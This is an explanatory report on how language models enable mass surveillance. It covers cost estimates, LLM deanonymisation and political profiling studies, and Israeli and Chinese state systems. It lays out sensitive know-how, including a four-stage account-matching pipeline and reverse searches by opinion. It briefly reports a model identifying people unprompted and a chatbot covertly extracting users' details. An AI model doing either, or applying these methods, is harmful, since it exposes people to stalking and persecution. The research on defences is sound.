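Suppose, for simplicity, that each embedding has only three numbers. The question "Who is organising a protest?" is (0.9, 0.1, 0.4), the cousins' call is (0.8, 0.2, 0.5), and a plumber's message about repairing the fountain is (0.1, 0.9, 0.2). The question's similarity is 0.98 to the call and 0.28 to the plumber's message. The call therefore appears near the top of the results, although neither cousin used the word "protest".

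A keyword search for "protest" would miss the call because the cousins never said the word, nor "march", "rally" or "demonstration". It would also return people discussing protests in the news and people using "protest" to mean "object". A search for "fountain" would find both the cousins and the plumber, but the analyst would have to know about the fountain already.

When an analyst types a question in ordinary language, the system computes the question's embedding, fetches the closest passages and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer. An AI agent can go further. MIT Technology Review's *How LLMs could supercharge mass surveillance in the US* (2026) quotes a researcher saying that an agent can gather information and make plans, "so it's not like a static search query". After finding the Beirut call, an agent might look for other calls that mention Karim, drums or leaving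 phones at home, and then report who appears in several of them. Just Security points out that such a system can find a person whose name nobody has typed, which matters because some rules apply only when an analyst enters a name.

Searching by meaning usually doesn't separate a statement from its negation. "I'm going on Thursday" and "I'm not going on Thursday" tend to have very similar embeddings, so the model that reads the results has to tell them apart. Exact search is generally better for a phone number or an unusual surname, so a sensible system would use both. Searching by meaning can also return innocent messages, since one that mentions drums, a fountain and no phones could be about a surprise party.

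Similar tools exist for video. Schneier (2026), in *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*, notes that people can now ask an AI questions about stored footage in ordinary language.

### What it costs to read everything

AI companies charge by the token, a word or piece of a word. The cost of having a model read a population's communications once is:

daily cost = people × words per day × tokens per word × price per token

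If each person in a country of 50 million produced 5,000 words a day in calls and messages, which is about half an hour of talk and probably an overestimate, the total would be about 333 billion tokens a day at 1.33 tokens per word. At $0.10 per million tokens, having a language model read all of it once would cost about $33,000 a day, or $12 million a year. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day gets through 120,000 words, so the same work would take about two million people.

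Text is much cheaper to process than images. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) used the same $0.10 price to estimate the cost of watching America's 100 million CCTV cameras. Processing one frame from each camera every ten seconds came to about $30 billion a year, some 2,500 times the cost of the reading above.

The $0.10 price is low and covers little besides reading. Zouhar and colleagues report that in 2026 they paid $0.20 to translate 1,000 texts averaging 20 words, and $1.00 to have a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, check 1,000 translations against specific rules. That is $10 and $50 per million words. At those rates, translating everything the 50 million people said would cost about $910 million a year, and checking all of it against a few rules would cost about $4.6 billion. These figures are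 probably too high for bulk work, because the researchers sent each short text separately with its own instructions, whereas an agency could put everything a person said in a day into one request. Even so, the $12 million figure depends heavily on using a cheap model for a simple task.

An agency would therefore probably have a cheap model read everything and a stronger one reread only what looked interesting. If the stronger model rereads a share *f* of the words, the cost becomes:

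daily cost = words per day × (cheap price per word + *f* × strong price per word)

If *f* is 1% and the strong model costs $50 per million words, the rereading costs $125,000 a day, nearly four times as much as reading everything the first time.

The cost of transcription depends on how much of the material is speech. If all of it is speech, spoken at 150 words a minute, the country produces about 28 million hours of audio a day. Srivastav and colleagues measured transcription speeds on one Nvidia A100, an AI chip from 2020. An open Nvidia model that covers 25 languages transcribed long English recordings at 1,000 times real time, with about 11% of words wrong. At that speed, transcribing all the audio would take about 1,160 chips running around the clock. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, that would cost about $20 million a year.

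| Step | Assumed price | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing every word | $2 per chip-hour | $56,000 | $20 million |
| One reading by a cheap model | $0.10 per million tokens | $33,000 | $12 million |
| Rereading 1% with a reasoning model | $50 per million words | $125,000 | $46 million |
| Total | | $214,000 | $78 million |

The total is about $1.56 per person per year. If the strong model reread 10% instead of 1%, the total would rise to about $490 million. OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 covers 99 languages, including Arabic, but it ran at only 69 times real time on long recordings, so using it would raise the transcription cost to roughly $300 million.

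Other factors lower the cost. Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a given level of AI capability gets ten times cheaper every year, though this may not continue. List prices also include a large margin. The semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel puts the cost of computing capacity at $10–15 million per megawatt and Anthropic's revenue at up to $50 million per megawatt. A government that ran an open-weight model on its own chips might therefore pay a fifth to a third of the list price, if it could get the chips.

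### What the sum leaves out

The calculation assumes that the agency already has the words, which end-to-end encryption may prevent on a national scale.

Storage is a smaller problem. At the low bit rates that phone networks use, a day's audio would take up about 100 terabytes and its transcripts about 1.5 terabytes. Embeddings would need more room than the transcripts, about 5 terabytes a day if every 200 words were stored as a list of 1,024 numbers. A large data centre could hold years of this data.

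The cost of integrating the data is harder to estimate. Calls, emails and chat messages arrive in different formats from different companies, with different identifiers for the same person, and engineers have to keep the connections working whenever a company changes something. These costs are mostly salaries, so they don't fall when tokens get cheaper.

The agency also needs people to act on the results. The stronger model rereads 1% of the material, or 2.5 billion words a day. Reading that much would take more than 20,000 people, about twenty times the staff of Department 26. If the model passed on only 1% of those words, about 200 readers could keep up. An officer would still need time to find out whether the cousins were planning a protest or a party.

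## How language models identify and profile people from their words

An agency looking for the Karim who is bringing drums would have to pick him out from the many Karims in Beirut. Suppose the city has 10,000 men of that name, one in 100 of them plays the drums, and one in 50 works near the fountain. If those two traits are unrelated, about two of the men have both. Deanonymisation, which means finding the real identity behind an anonymous or pseudonymous record, usually works this way, by combining clues that don't identify anyone on their own until very few people match them all.

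### Identification before language models

The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed more than twenty years ago that postcode, birth date and sex together single out 87% of Americans. A postcode area with 10,000 residents has about 58,000 possible combinations of sex and birth date (2 sexes × 365 days × 80 years), so most residents have a combination that nobody else there shares. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb. A 2013 study of mobile phone data found that four records of where and when a phone was used were enough to single out 95% of users. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues recount this history in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) and note that pseudonymous accounts on sites such as Reddit nevertheless stayed fairly safe.

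The reason is that these methods needed structured data, such as a table with a column for each film. The Netflix attack compared two people's lists of films and gave more weight to unusual ones. In the version that Lermen and colleagues rebuilt for comparison, the weight is:

weight of a film = 1 ÷ log(1 + number of people who rated it)

A film that 10 people rated counts nearly four times as much as one that 10,000 people rated. No similar method works directly on ten years of chat about jobs, pets and traffic. Someone had to read the posts and work out what they revealed, and skilled investigators did that only for important targets.

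### Inferring traits from ordinary posts

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) showed that a language model could infer personal details from what people write. In one example, a commenter mentioned getting stuck at a nasty intersection "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, inferred that the writer was in Melbourne, where drivers make hook turns.

Researchers gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight traits of each user. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worse on location (86.2%), age (78.3%) and income (62.5%). The researchers estimate that the model cost 1/100 as much as human readers and took 1/240 of the time.

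The researchers scored GPT-4 against their own readings of the profiles, leaving out the readings they were unsure about. The accuracy figures therefore measure how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful person who could also search the web and see which forum each comment came from. The researchers also took the comments from forums they thought likely to reveal personal details. But the model needed no special training, whereas earlier author-profiling software needed labelled examples for each trait.

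An operator can also use a chatbot to draw personal details out of people. In the same study, a chatbot secretly instructed to find out its users' home, age and sex got 59% of these details right while appearing to make small talk. The researchers used simulated users because they thought testing this on real people would be unethical.

### From traits to names

Lermen and colleagues tested whether language models could go on to identify the person. They started with 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages in their public profiles, so the researchers already knew who they were. A language model summarised each user's posts, removing names, web addresses, usernames and anything else that would lead straight to the person if typed into a search engine, but keeping universities, home towns, hobbies and the names of colleagues.

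An AI agent then received the summary and searched the web for the person. It named 226 of the 338 correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no name for the others, for a recall of 67% and a precision of 90%. Each attempt cost $1–4, so a million accounts would cost $1–4 million, which a government could easily afford.

Lermen and colleagues also tested the agent on text from people who were really anonymous. The AI company Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about how they used AI, after redacting some identifying details. Lermen and colleagues ran the agent on the 33 who had talked about their past research. They judged that it named nine correctly and two wrongly, and it refused or gave up on the other 22. They had no list of true names to check against, so the count of nine is uncertain.

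### The four stages

An agent that searches the open web is hard to study because nobody can tell how much the search engine contributed. For larger tests, Lermen and colleagues built a system that matches people across two fixed collections of profiles. They describe its four stages but did not release the code, to avoid enabling misuse. Suppose the system is given the LinkedIn page of a nurse in Leeds who retrained as a programmer, and has to find her Hacker News account among 89,000 others.

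- **Extract.** A language model reads everything each account has posted and writes a short biography. One might mention hospital shifts, a late start in programming and a dislike of Yorkshire's trains.
- **Search.** Another model turns each biography into an embedding, and the system fetches the 100 accounts closest in meaning to the nurse's LinkedIn page.
- **Reason.** A cheap model picks the likeliest of the 100, or none. A stronger model then compares that one account with the page in detail.
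- **Calibrate.** The stronger model states how confident it is, and the system reports only matches above a threshold.

This order saves compute because the more compute-intensive model examines only one candidate for each person. Embeddings need little enough compute to run on every account, but they often fail to rank the right one first. At 99% precision, the system found 4.4% of the LinkedIn users with the search stage alone and 45.1% with all four stages.

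Two other tests used Reddit. In one, the researchers split each person's film reviews between a large film forum and several smaller ones, then tried to match the halves. In the other, they compared what people wrote before and after a one-year gap, which is roughly like recognising someone who has abandoned an account and opened a new one. Here the last stage was different. A model compared proposed matches two at a time to rank them by plausibility.

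| Matching task | Accounts to choose from | Older method, recall at 99% precision | Language models, recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn page to Hacker News account | 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
| Reddit film reviews in different forums | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |
| Reddit comments before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 | Near 0% | About a third |

The film task was hard because the system could use only reviews, and 48% of users had just one film in common between the two halves of their reviews. At 90% precision, the system matched 3.1% of people with one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

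### Larger pools and harder targets

A larger pool contains more people who resemble the target by chance. Lermen and colleagues varied the number of Hacker News accounts and found that recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. The line they fitted is:

recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(number of candidates)

Recall falls by about nine percentage points with each tenfold increase in the pool. For a country of 50 million people, the formula gives a recall of about 30%. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest pool tested was more than 500 times smaller, but it suggests that size alone would not defeat the method.

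A bigger obstacle is probably that the accounts tested are easier to match than those of people who want to stay anonymous. Someone who links a Hacker News account to a LinkedIn page is not trying to hide, and probably writes more freely about work than someone who is. The two halves of one Reddit account are also likely to resemble each other more than a person's official and secret accounts would. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge both differences and say that their recall figures may be too high.

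They argue that precision should fall less, because a well-calibrated system given a vaguer profile will decline to answer instead of guessing. Their smaller tests give this mixed support. Among 36 Reddit users who had asked for career advice, the agent named only nine correctly but made one mistake. Among 25 academics on Reddit, it named 13 correctly and five wrongly, a precision of 72%.

Most of the tests also assumed that the person being sought was in the pool. The researchers estimated that if only one search in 10,000 had a true match, the system would still find about 9% of the matches at 90% precision. So only a few people are distinctive enough to find under almost any conditions.

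### Later results

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested newer models in October on 822 invented interviews. Each contained facts about a real person who had answered questions on a Reddit forum and linked to a web page about themselves. The five best of 15 model set-ups named 47–48% of the people. Two of the five used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which a government can download and run without the developer's supervision. Three open-weight models could name 15–28% of the people without web search, from what they had learned in training.

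Six of the set-ups also gave useful confidence ratings. Only 18–45% of all the names they proposed were right, but 89–97% of the names they marked as high-confidence were. Other models' ratings were much less reliable, so an operator would have to test each model on people whose identities the operator already knew.

Wen and Li also searched all 1,250 interviews in Anthropic's collection, which covers other professions as well as scientists. They verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. This is lower than the 48% for the invented interviews partly because they used a smaller model and needed evidence that a human could check. It is probably also because everyone in the invented interviews had a public page about their life and work, which many ordinary professionals don't have.

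A government would also have records such as tax files, phone locations and employment records to compare with the text. None of these experiments used such records, and someone a search engine cannot find may be easy to find in them. If a state can match clues against its own files, the 3.4% figure probably understates what it could do.

Language models can also repeat the older attacks without a specialist. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave GPT-5 plain-English instructions to match people to Netflix records in a pool of 1,000. Given only two films, with imprecise dates and ratings, GPT-5 succeeded 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0–60.2% for the original method and 53.3% for Claude 4.5. With four or more films, all the methods succeeded at least 90% of the time, so the main change is that the attacker no longer needs to know how to build a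 matching method.

Researchers gave an AI agent 40 search histories that AOL had released in 2006. They chose histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests, and excluded people who had searched for their own names. The agent identified ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. Linking a name to a search history can expose years of that person's searches about illness, debt and divorce.

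What chatbot users write can also identify them. Some pay an intermediary to pass on their questions without their names, so that the AI company cannot tell who is asking. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, compared the embeddings of such questions with those of older conversations whose authors were known. They linked at least one conversation to the right person for 50–75% of programmers, but for at most about 10% of general users. These results allowed for wrongly matching up to 10% of people who were not in the records. The programmers were also easier to tell apart because there were only about 30 of them, compared with 500 to 1,500 general users.

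### Political views and the reverse search

A government looking for opponents may care more about people's beliefs than about their age or income. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, could tell Republicans from Democrats. The test covered 3,511 Debate.org members who had stated their party, and about 2,000 Reddit users whose comments were popular in a forum for conservatives or one for Democrats.

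They scored the model with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Random guessing of people's party scores about 0.5 when the parties are equally represented, and a perfect system scores 1. On Reddit posts outside the politics category, GPT-4o scored 0.61 when it judged a person's comments in one forum at a time. When the researchers combined its most confident judgements about each person, the score rose to 0.80. The equivalent score on Debate.org was 0.69. Arguments about religion there were almost as revealing (0.74) as arguments about politics (0.75), while those about sport, music and fashion were less revealing. Names such as Taylor Swift and Tesla made the model more confident because they have become politically charged.

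This task was easier than sorting a whole population. Everyone in the sample belonged to one of two political camps, and the Reddit users were active enough to win approval from fellow partisans. The model never had to recognise somebody with mixed views or no interest in politics.

Inferences like these make a reverse search possible, in which the operator starts with an opinion and finds everyone who seems to hold it, instead of starting with a person and looking for their opinions. The operator runs a question over each person's posts or messages, stores the score next to their name, and sorts the list. According to Just Security, an analyst might ask, for example, who holds "unAmerican" views, who is likely to take part in a protest against ICE, or who is likely to organise an anti-abortion rally.

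Older tools such as Palantir's could list people by opinion only if someone had already recorded those opinions, but a language model can infer them from what people write. If it can also identify pseudonymous authors, the list may include people who took care never to discuss politics under their own names.

Some of the people on the list won't hold the view, and if the view is rare, they may be the majority. The model's confidence can only partly help identify these errors. It did track accuracy in Lee and colleagues' tests, but Just Security cites a study in which five language models overestimated the chance that their answers were correct by 20–60%. An agency can check a guess about where someone lives against an address, but it has no comparable record of who is secretly "unAmerican", so it could use a bad classifier for years without finding out.

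### Removing the clues from text

The usual way to anonymise a text is to mask names, places, dates and organisations, but a language model can often infer the masked details from what remains. Staab and colleagues used a commercial Microsoft tool to mask the Reddit comments in their study, and GPT-4's accuracy at inferring the writers' locations fell from 86% to about 55%. The tool removed the place names it detected but left indirect clues, such as a mention of a hook turn, a traffic manoeuvre associated with Melbourne. Masking names in intelligence reports has the same weakness, because the remaining text can still reveal who a person is.

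A language model can find such clues and remove them. In *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (2024), Staab, Vero and colleagues used one model to infer a commenter's traits and explain its reasoning, and another to rewrite the passages that revealed them, for up to five rounds. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring traits fell from 86.7% on the original comments to 41.6%, compared with 66.3% after masking with the Microsoft tool. After three rounds, GPT-4 could still identify the right country 46% of the time but the right city only 1.3% of the time. Each round cost less than 3.5 cents per comment, and readers found the rewritten comments far more natural than masked text.

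Those tests did not let the attacker search the web. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, took 53 of the Anthropic interviews that an agent had already traced to a person or a small group, such as a paper's authors. They anonymised the interviews in several ways and attacked them again with three models. Their own method, AURA, uses a web-searching model to work out which details are risky in each interview, then rewrites only those passages.

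| Method | Still identified, out of 53 | Useful information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names and similar details | 26–40 | 96% |
| One rewrite with a short instruction | 11–18 | 87% |
| Repeated rewriting, as in Staab and colleagues | 10–12 | 66% |
| AURA with risks chosen for each interview | 0–7 | 72–76% |
| Differential privacy, strictest setting | 0 | 0% |

Differential privacy adds random changes to the text and offers a mathematical guarantee. At the strictest setting, it protected everyone but made the text useless to researchers. AURA balanced privacy and usefulness better, but it has no such guarantee, and a stronger model might find clues that these three models missed.

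Replacing true facts with plausible false ones can also make people harder to identify. In Wen and Li's tests on 143 interviews where at least one model had identified the interviewee, this cut the average success rate from 75% to 34%. Masking names cut it only to 62%. Several of the models detected the contradictions but treated them as transcription errors and still identified the right person.

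Rewriting also did almost nothing to protect the chatbot users whom Pham and colleagues studied. This is probably because the attacker was comparing new conversations with old ones rather than looking for biographical details, and someone working on the same program in March and June will ask about the same things even if a model rephrases the questions.

### Instructions, scraping limits and silence

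AI companies can train or instruct their models not to identify people. When Wen and Li added a privacy instruction, the average rate of correct identification fell to 22%, a bigger drop than any rewriting of the text produced. Two set-ups identified nobody correctly, although one of them, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, still came across the person's name while researching 62% of the interviews. The instruction protects people only from operators who leave it in place, and an agency running its own copy of an open-weight model would have no reason to keep it.

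Refusals are also hard to design, because the steps in the process, such as summarising a profile, computing embeddings and ranking candidates, all have innocent uses. Ko and colleagues found that a model may even identify someone without being asked. In one set of tests, Claude 4.5 linked an anonymous record to the right person in 16 of 20 cases when the task was an innocuous analysis.

Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites limit how fast anyone can download posts, detect automated scraping and restrict bulk exports. They did not measure how much this would help. These steps would make it harder for a stalker or a small company to collect posts, but they come too late for much of what people have already written. For one of their tests, the researchers took Reddit comments from archives that anyone can download. A government may also be able to get posts from the website with a legal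 order or buy them from a broker.

The surest defence is not to publish the text. Earlier researchers reached the same conclusion about supposedly anonymous tables, and the film tests show that sharing less helps even if people still share something. But a forum where nobody mentions their job, town or illness is not much use to its members. A person who starts being careful now also has to worry about their last ten years of posts, which a model can analyse as easily as new ones.

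## State systems in Israel and China that analyse communications

Israel and China are two of the best-documented cases of states using AI to analyse the communications of large populations. The evidence ranges from leaked company files and officials' public talks to accounts from unnamed intelligence officers, and some of the most striking claims are the least well supported.

### Unit 8200's archive of Palestinian calls

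Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's electronic spying unit, roughly equivalent to the NSA. It used to store the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it considered suspects. From about 2022, it stored the calls of millions on Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, according to *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, an August 2025 investigation by +972 Magazine with the Hebrew outlet Local Call and *The Guardian*. The investigation drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources.

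Unit 8200 expanded the archive because picking targets in advance had failed. Many of the Palestinians who carried out a wave of stabbings in 2015 were teenagers unknown to the security services. Yossi Sariel, who took command of the unit in 2021, wrote in a book that year that some attackers did not know what they would do even a day beforehand. An officer who served under him described his solution as "tracking everyone, all the time".

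Several sources said the aim was to store "a million calls an hour". Arab News' *Israel's Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud* explains that the army's own servers could not hold the calls of about 3 million people in the West Bank and 2.3 million in Gaza. A million calls an hour around the clock would be about 4.5 calls a day for each of those people, including babies, so Unit 8200 was probably aiming to keep nearly every call.

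The leaked documents suggest that Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in July 2025, but do not show how much belonged to Unit 8200. Sources put the intercepted calls at up to 8,000 terabytes, according to *The Guardian*'s follow-up report, carried by the Irish Examiner as *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. The reporters equate 11,500 terabytes with about 200 million hours of audio. At that rate, 8,000 terabytes would be about 140 million hours, or 26 hours for each Palestinian in the two territories. If the unit compressed its recordings as heavily as phone networks do, it could store more than ten times as many hours in the same space.

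Microsoft at first said it knew of no such surveillance. In September 2025 it cut off some of the unit's services after a company review found that its cloud and AI products were helping to carry out mass surveillance of Palestinians, according to Associated Press' *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products*. The review's finding is the best on-the-record confirmation that the surveillance took place, and it is hard to reconcile with the army's statement in August that Microsoft had played no part in storing or processing its data. The 8,000-terabyte figure and nearly all the claims about how officers used the recordings still come from unnamed sources.

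The archive has probably survived the cut-off, because the unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first report. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud.

### Machine translation and arrests in the West Bank

Sources in +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a March 2025 investigation with the same partners, said Unit 8200 uses small language models to transcribe conversations, translate them from spoken Arabic into Hebrew and classify them. This reduces the need for soldiers fluent in Arabic to listen to the stored calls. A system called "noisy message" rates how dangerous each text message seems. Two sources said the models pick out people who express anger at the occupation or a wish to attack Israelis. Another described a model that searches for words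 suggesting "troublemaking", and said the army had tried to predict who would throw stones when soldiers raided a village.

The translations also let officers in the West Bank who know no Arabic read intercepted conversations without waiting for the unit's language centres, and choose people to arrest from a growing list in each town. Sources said this had greatly increased the number of arrests. One said a division commander sometimes simply wants to reach 100 arrests a month.

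Israeli military law makes such arrests easy because it allows administrative detention, in which the army can hold a Palestinian without charge or trial for renewable six-month terms, on evidence the detainee cannot see. Several sources said a vague suspicion is often enough. An officer who had recently served in the West Bank said that when the army wants to arrest somebody and lacks a good reason, it looks for one in the archive, and that hardly anyone there is still "clean".

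None of these sources gave the number of arrests the models led to. Arrests in the West Bank also rose because of the war that began in October 2023, so AI's share of the increase is unclear. The description of how officers use the system is more convincing because it comes from several people, some of whom worked with the material. It also doesn't depend on the models being accurate, since an officer searching years of someone's calls for a pretext needs only one remark that sounds bad in translation.

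Other sources said the archive had saved Israeli lives by identifying people who talked of becoming martyrs. Both accounts could be true. Unit 8200's failure to foresee the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 is weak evidence against the archive's usefulness, because the archive seems to have focused on the West Bank at the time. An intelligence officer said enthusiasm for storing Gaza's calls grew only after the war began.

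The army did not answer the reporters' specific questions about the models. It said that professionals oversee any use of technological tools through a rigorous process, to make the intelligence as accurate as possible.

### The large Arabic model

Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an Israeli officer, told a Tel Aviv conference in 2024 that the army had set out to collect "all the data the State of Israel has ever had in Arabic" to train a large language model. He presented himself as the project's leader. Existing models could handle the standard Arabic of newspapers but not the dialects that Palestinians speak. Ori Goshen, co-founder of the Israeli company AI21 Labs, confirmed that some of his employees had worked on the model while on reserve duty.

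A single unnamed source put the training set at 100 billion words, partly from surveillance. At 150 words a minute, that is about 11 million hours of talk, or roughly two hours for each Palestinian in the West Bank and Gaza. A security source said that even calls with no intelligence value, such as someone saying they are waiting outside the school, were "gold" for training, because hardly any transcripts of spoken Palestinian Arabic exist online. Collecting everyone's calls therefore gave the army training data for a tool it could use to search those calls.

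The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and in March 2025 +972 Magazine could not establish whether the army had deployed it. Ynet's later article *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages*, which summarises a *New York Times* report based on Israeli and American officials, suggests that the army had used at least an early version. It describes a chatbot that the army built with a large Arabic model. Analysts used it to study reactions in Arabic-speaking countries after Israel killed the Hezbollah leader Hassan Nasrallah in September 2024. The chatbot missed some modern slang and once returned pictures of pipes when asked for weapons, and officers who specialised in dialects had to correct it.

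The two reports are probably about the same project. Sources said the army wanted the chatbot to answer questions about individual Palestinians from the call archive, which would be a much bigger step than summarising reactions abroad, but neither report says that the chatbot does this. The army has publicly presented another chatbot, Genie, which Ynet's *Like ChatGPT, only secret* describes as a tool for searching the army's own operational records.

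### Lavender

Lavender is a classifier that the Israeli army used in Gaza to pick out people for air strikes. It started with data on confirmed Hamas members and looked for other people with similar characteristics. Sources told +972 Magazine and Local Call that it marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. They said the army knew it had an error rate of 10%, and that soldiers checked its results only as a "rubber stamp". The army then bombed many of these people, usually at home with their families.

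If the 10% means that Lavender's precision was 90%, a list of 30,000 names would contain 3,000 people who were not militants. The figure does not measure recall, the share of all militants that Lavender identified. It also depends on whom the army counted as a militant, since some of the errors would count as correct under a broader definition.

The Israeli army says that its assessments of harm to civilians comply with the law of armed conflict, according to the NZ Herald. But this statement doesn't address the complaint about Lavender, that soldiers barely checked whether the target was a militant. Ynet agrees in substance that the system was "not flawless", but describes it as one aid to choosing targets early in the war. The two accounts differ mainly over how much human judgement remained.

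### The Xinjiang policing platform

China's best-known surveillance system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, worked without language models. By 2017, officials were using it to decide whom to investigate in Xinjiang, a north-western region with 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes how the system worked. The organisation obtained a copy of the mobile app that officials used, and Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineered it.

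The platform collected data from cameras, checkpoints, electricity meters, petrol stations, parcel deliveries and devices that detect nearby phones. Officials visiting people's homes added details such as height, blood type and religious practice. The platform linked all of this data to each person's national identity number.

It then seems to have applied mostly simple rules. For example, if a car's driver was not its registered owner, someone had to investigate. The app listed 36 types of people for special attention, including those who had stopped using a smartphone, seldom used their front door or collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm". It also treated 51 network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many virtual private networks, which hide what a person does online. Uyghurs therefore risked attracting attention by encrypting their messages.

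When a rule applied to someone, the platform sent an "investigative mission" to a local officer's phone. The officer questioned the person and reported back through the app. Police sent some of the people the platform flagged to political education camps, which by credible estimates held up to a million people at the time. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020), a news release about a leaked list of detainees, concluded that the programme arbitrarily selected people for possible detention.

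China's government says it was fighting terrorism, separatism and extremism, and that its systems target terrorists "with precision". In March 2019 it claimed to have arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. The region had suffered attacks, including a 2014 market bombing in Urumqi. But a search for terrorists would not need to flag everyone with an unusual electricity bill, and Human Rights Watch found that many, if not most, of the behaviours on the list had no clear link to terrorism.

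Human Rights Watch studied the app without logging in or connecting to the central servers. It could see what the platform prompted officers to do, but not whether the central system also used more advanced analysis. The developers did not reply to the organisation's questions.

The platform also required a lot of human labour. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch people in Xinjiang, about one for every 65 Turkic Muslims. East Germany had one Stasi informer for every 85 people, although many of the officials in Xinjiang also had other jobs. One official complained that colleagues had worked so hard to keep up with the platform that their eyes were red. Automatic flags added to the officials' work, because someone had to follow up each one in person.

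### Language models in Chinese censorship

The fullest survey of newer systems is *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that advises the Australian government. The Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against authoritarian governments, paid for the report. Most of its evidence on surveillance comes from procurement notices, job advertisements, company websites, police announcements and state media. A procurement notice shows what an agency wanted to buy, which may be more than it got. Ryan and colleagues did not check most of the claims in detail and warn that both sellers and officials have reasons to exaggerate.

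The evidence is strongest for censorship, because companies openly sell censorship products. Chinese law makes internet platforms responsible for what their users say, so platforms need cheap ways to check it. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, advertises a system that scans text, images, audio and video, gives users risk scores and increases the penalties for repeat offenders. The system can also check group chats, nicknames and internal announcements in Tencent's workplace software. The search company Baidu sells a censorship system that customers can run on their own servers.

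These systems usually scan everything first and send the doubtful cases to people. Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 advertisements for human censors in 2025. Employers wanted "political acumen" and a sense for news, because software still handled satire, coded language and sudden changes in what the Communist Party would tolerate poorly. The jobs usually paid 3,000–6,000 yuan a month (about $420–840), which is low for office work in a large city. The censors also mark the software's mistakes so that engineers can improve it, which may eventually reduce the censors' work.

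Censorship and surveillance overlap here because a program that finds forbidden messages can also record who sent them. Baidu says it has worked with police on more than 100 criminal cases. Those cases concerned fraud and cybercrime, but the company could use the same channel to report political speech.

Minority languages are a weak point for China's systems because the country's roughly 12 million Uyghurs and 6 million Tibetans are too few to make it worthwhile for companies to build good models of their languages. The state is paying for them instead. In 2023 the Ministry of Education set up a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that develops models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. One of its aims is a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" to detect topics, follow trends and judge the feelings expressed in posts and videos. The laboratory says this is necessary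 because people with "ulterior motives" spread false information to damage ethnic unity. Its published plans do not show how well the models work or whether police use them.

### Police, courts and prisons

Chinese cities have built "city brains", control centres that combine camera feeds, sensors and official records. The one in Shanghai's Pudong district had access to at least 290,000 cameras in 2021. A town in the district asked Baidu for software that would raise an alarm when a crowd gathered. In 2025, Hangzhou and many local police forces announced that they had added DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight language model, to their systems. Police in Weiyuan County, in Gansu province, said their system analysed suspects' movements and vehicles. Ryan and colleagues think these uses of generative AI are at a fairly early stage, and some police forces may have made their announcements mainly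 to show that they had followed a national policy.

The evidence on the courts is better, at least for older software. In 2019 Shanghai launched the 206 System, a case-handling platform built by the speech recognition company iFlyTek. Two academics with inside access to data from 2018 to 2021 confirmed that the system used more than 50 factors, including occupation, assets and credit history, to assess whether to detain or release a suspect. Prosecutors told defendants what the system had recommended but not how accurate it was or what data it used.

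Shanghai's prosecutors began training language models on more than 200,000 legal documents in 2023 and added DeepSeek in March 2025. Their system recommends sentences and reviews evidence. Prosecutors have to give reasons and fill in an approval form if they want to drop a case that the system recommends prosecuting, or if they prefer probation when it recommends prison. In both examples, which Shanghai gives, the prosecutor is more lenient than the model, so the paperwork may well push prosecutors towards harsher decisions.

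China's Supreme People's Court said in 2022 that AI would only assist judges and would never make rulings. It also told every court to have a competent AI system by 2025. Even if courts follow the rule against AI rulings, it may make little difference when judges and prosecutors have to justify disagreeing with the software but not agreeing with it. China's courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024, so a defendant had very little chance of correcting a mistake at trial even without AI.

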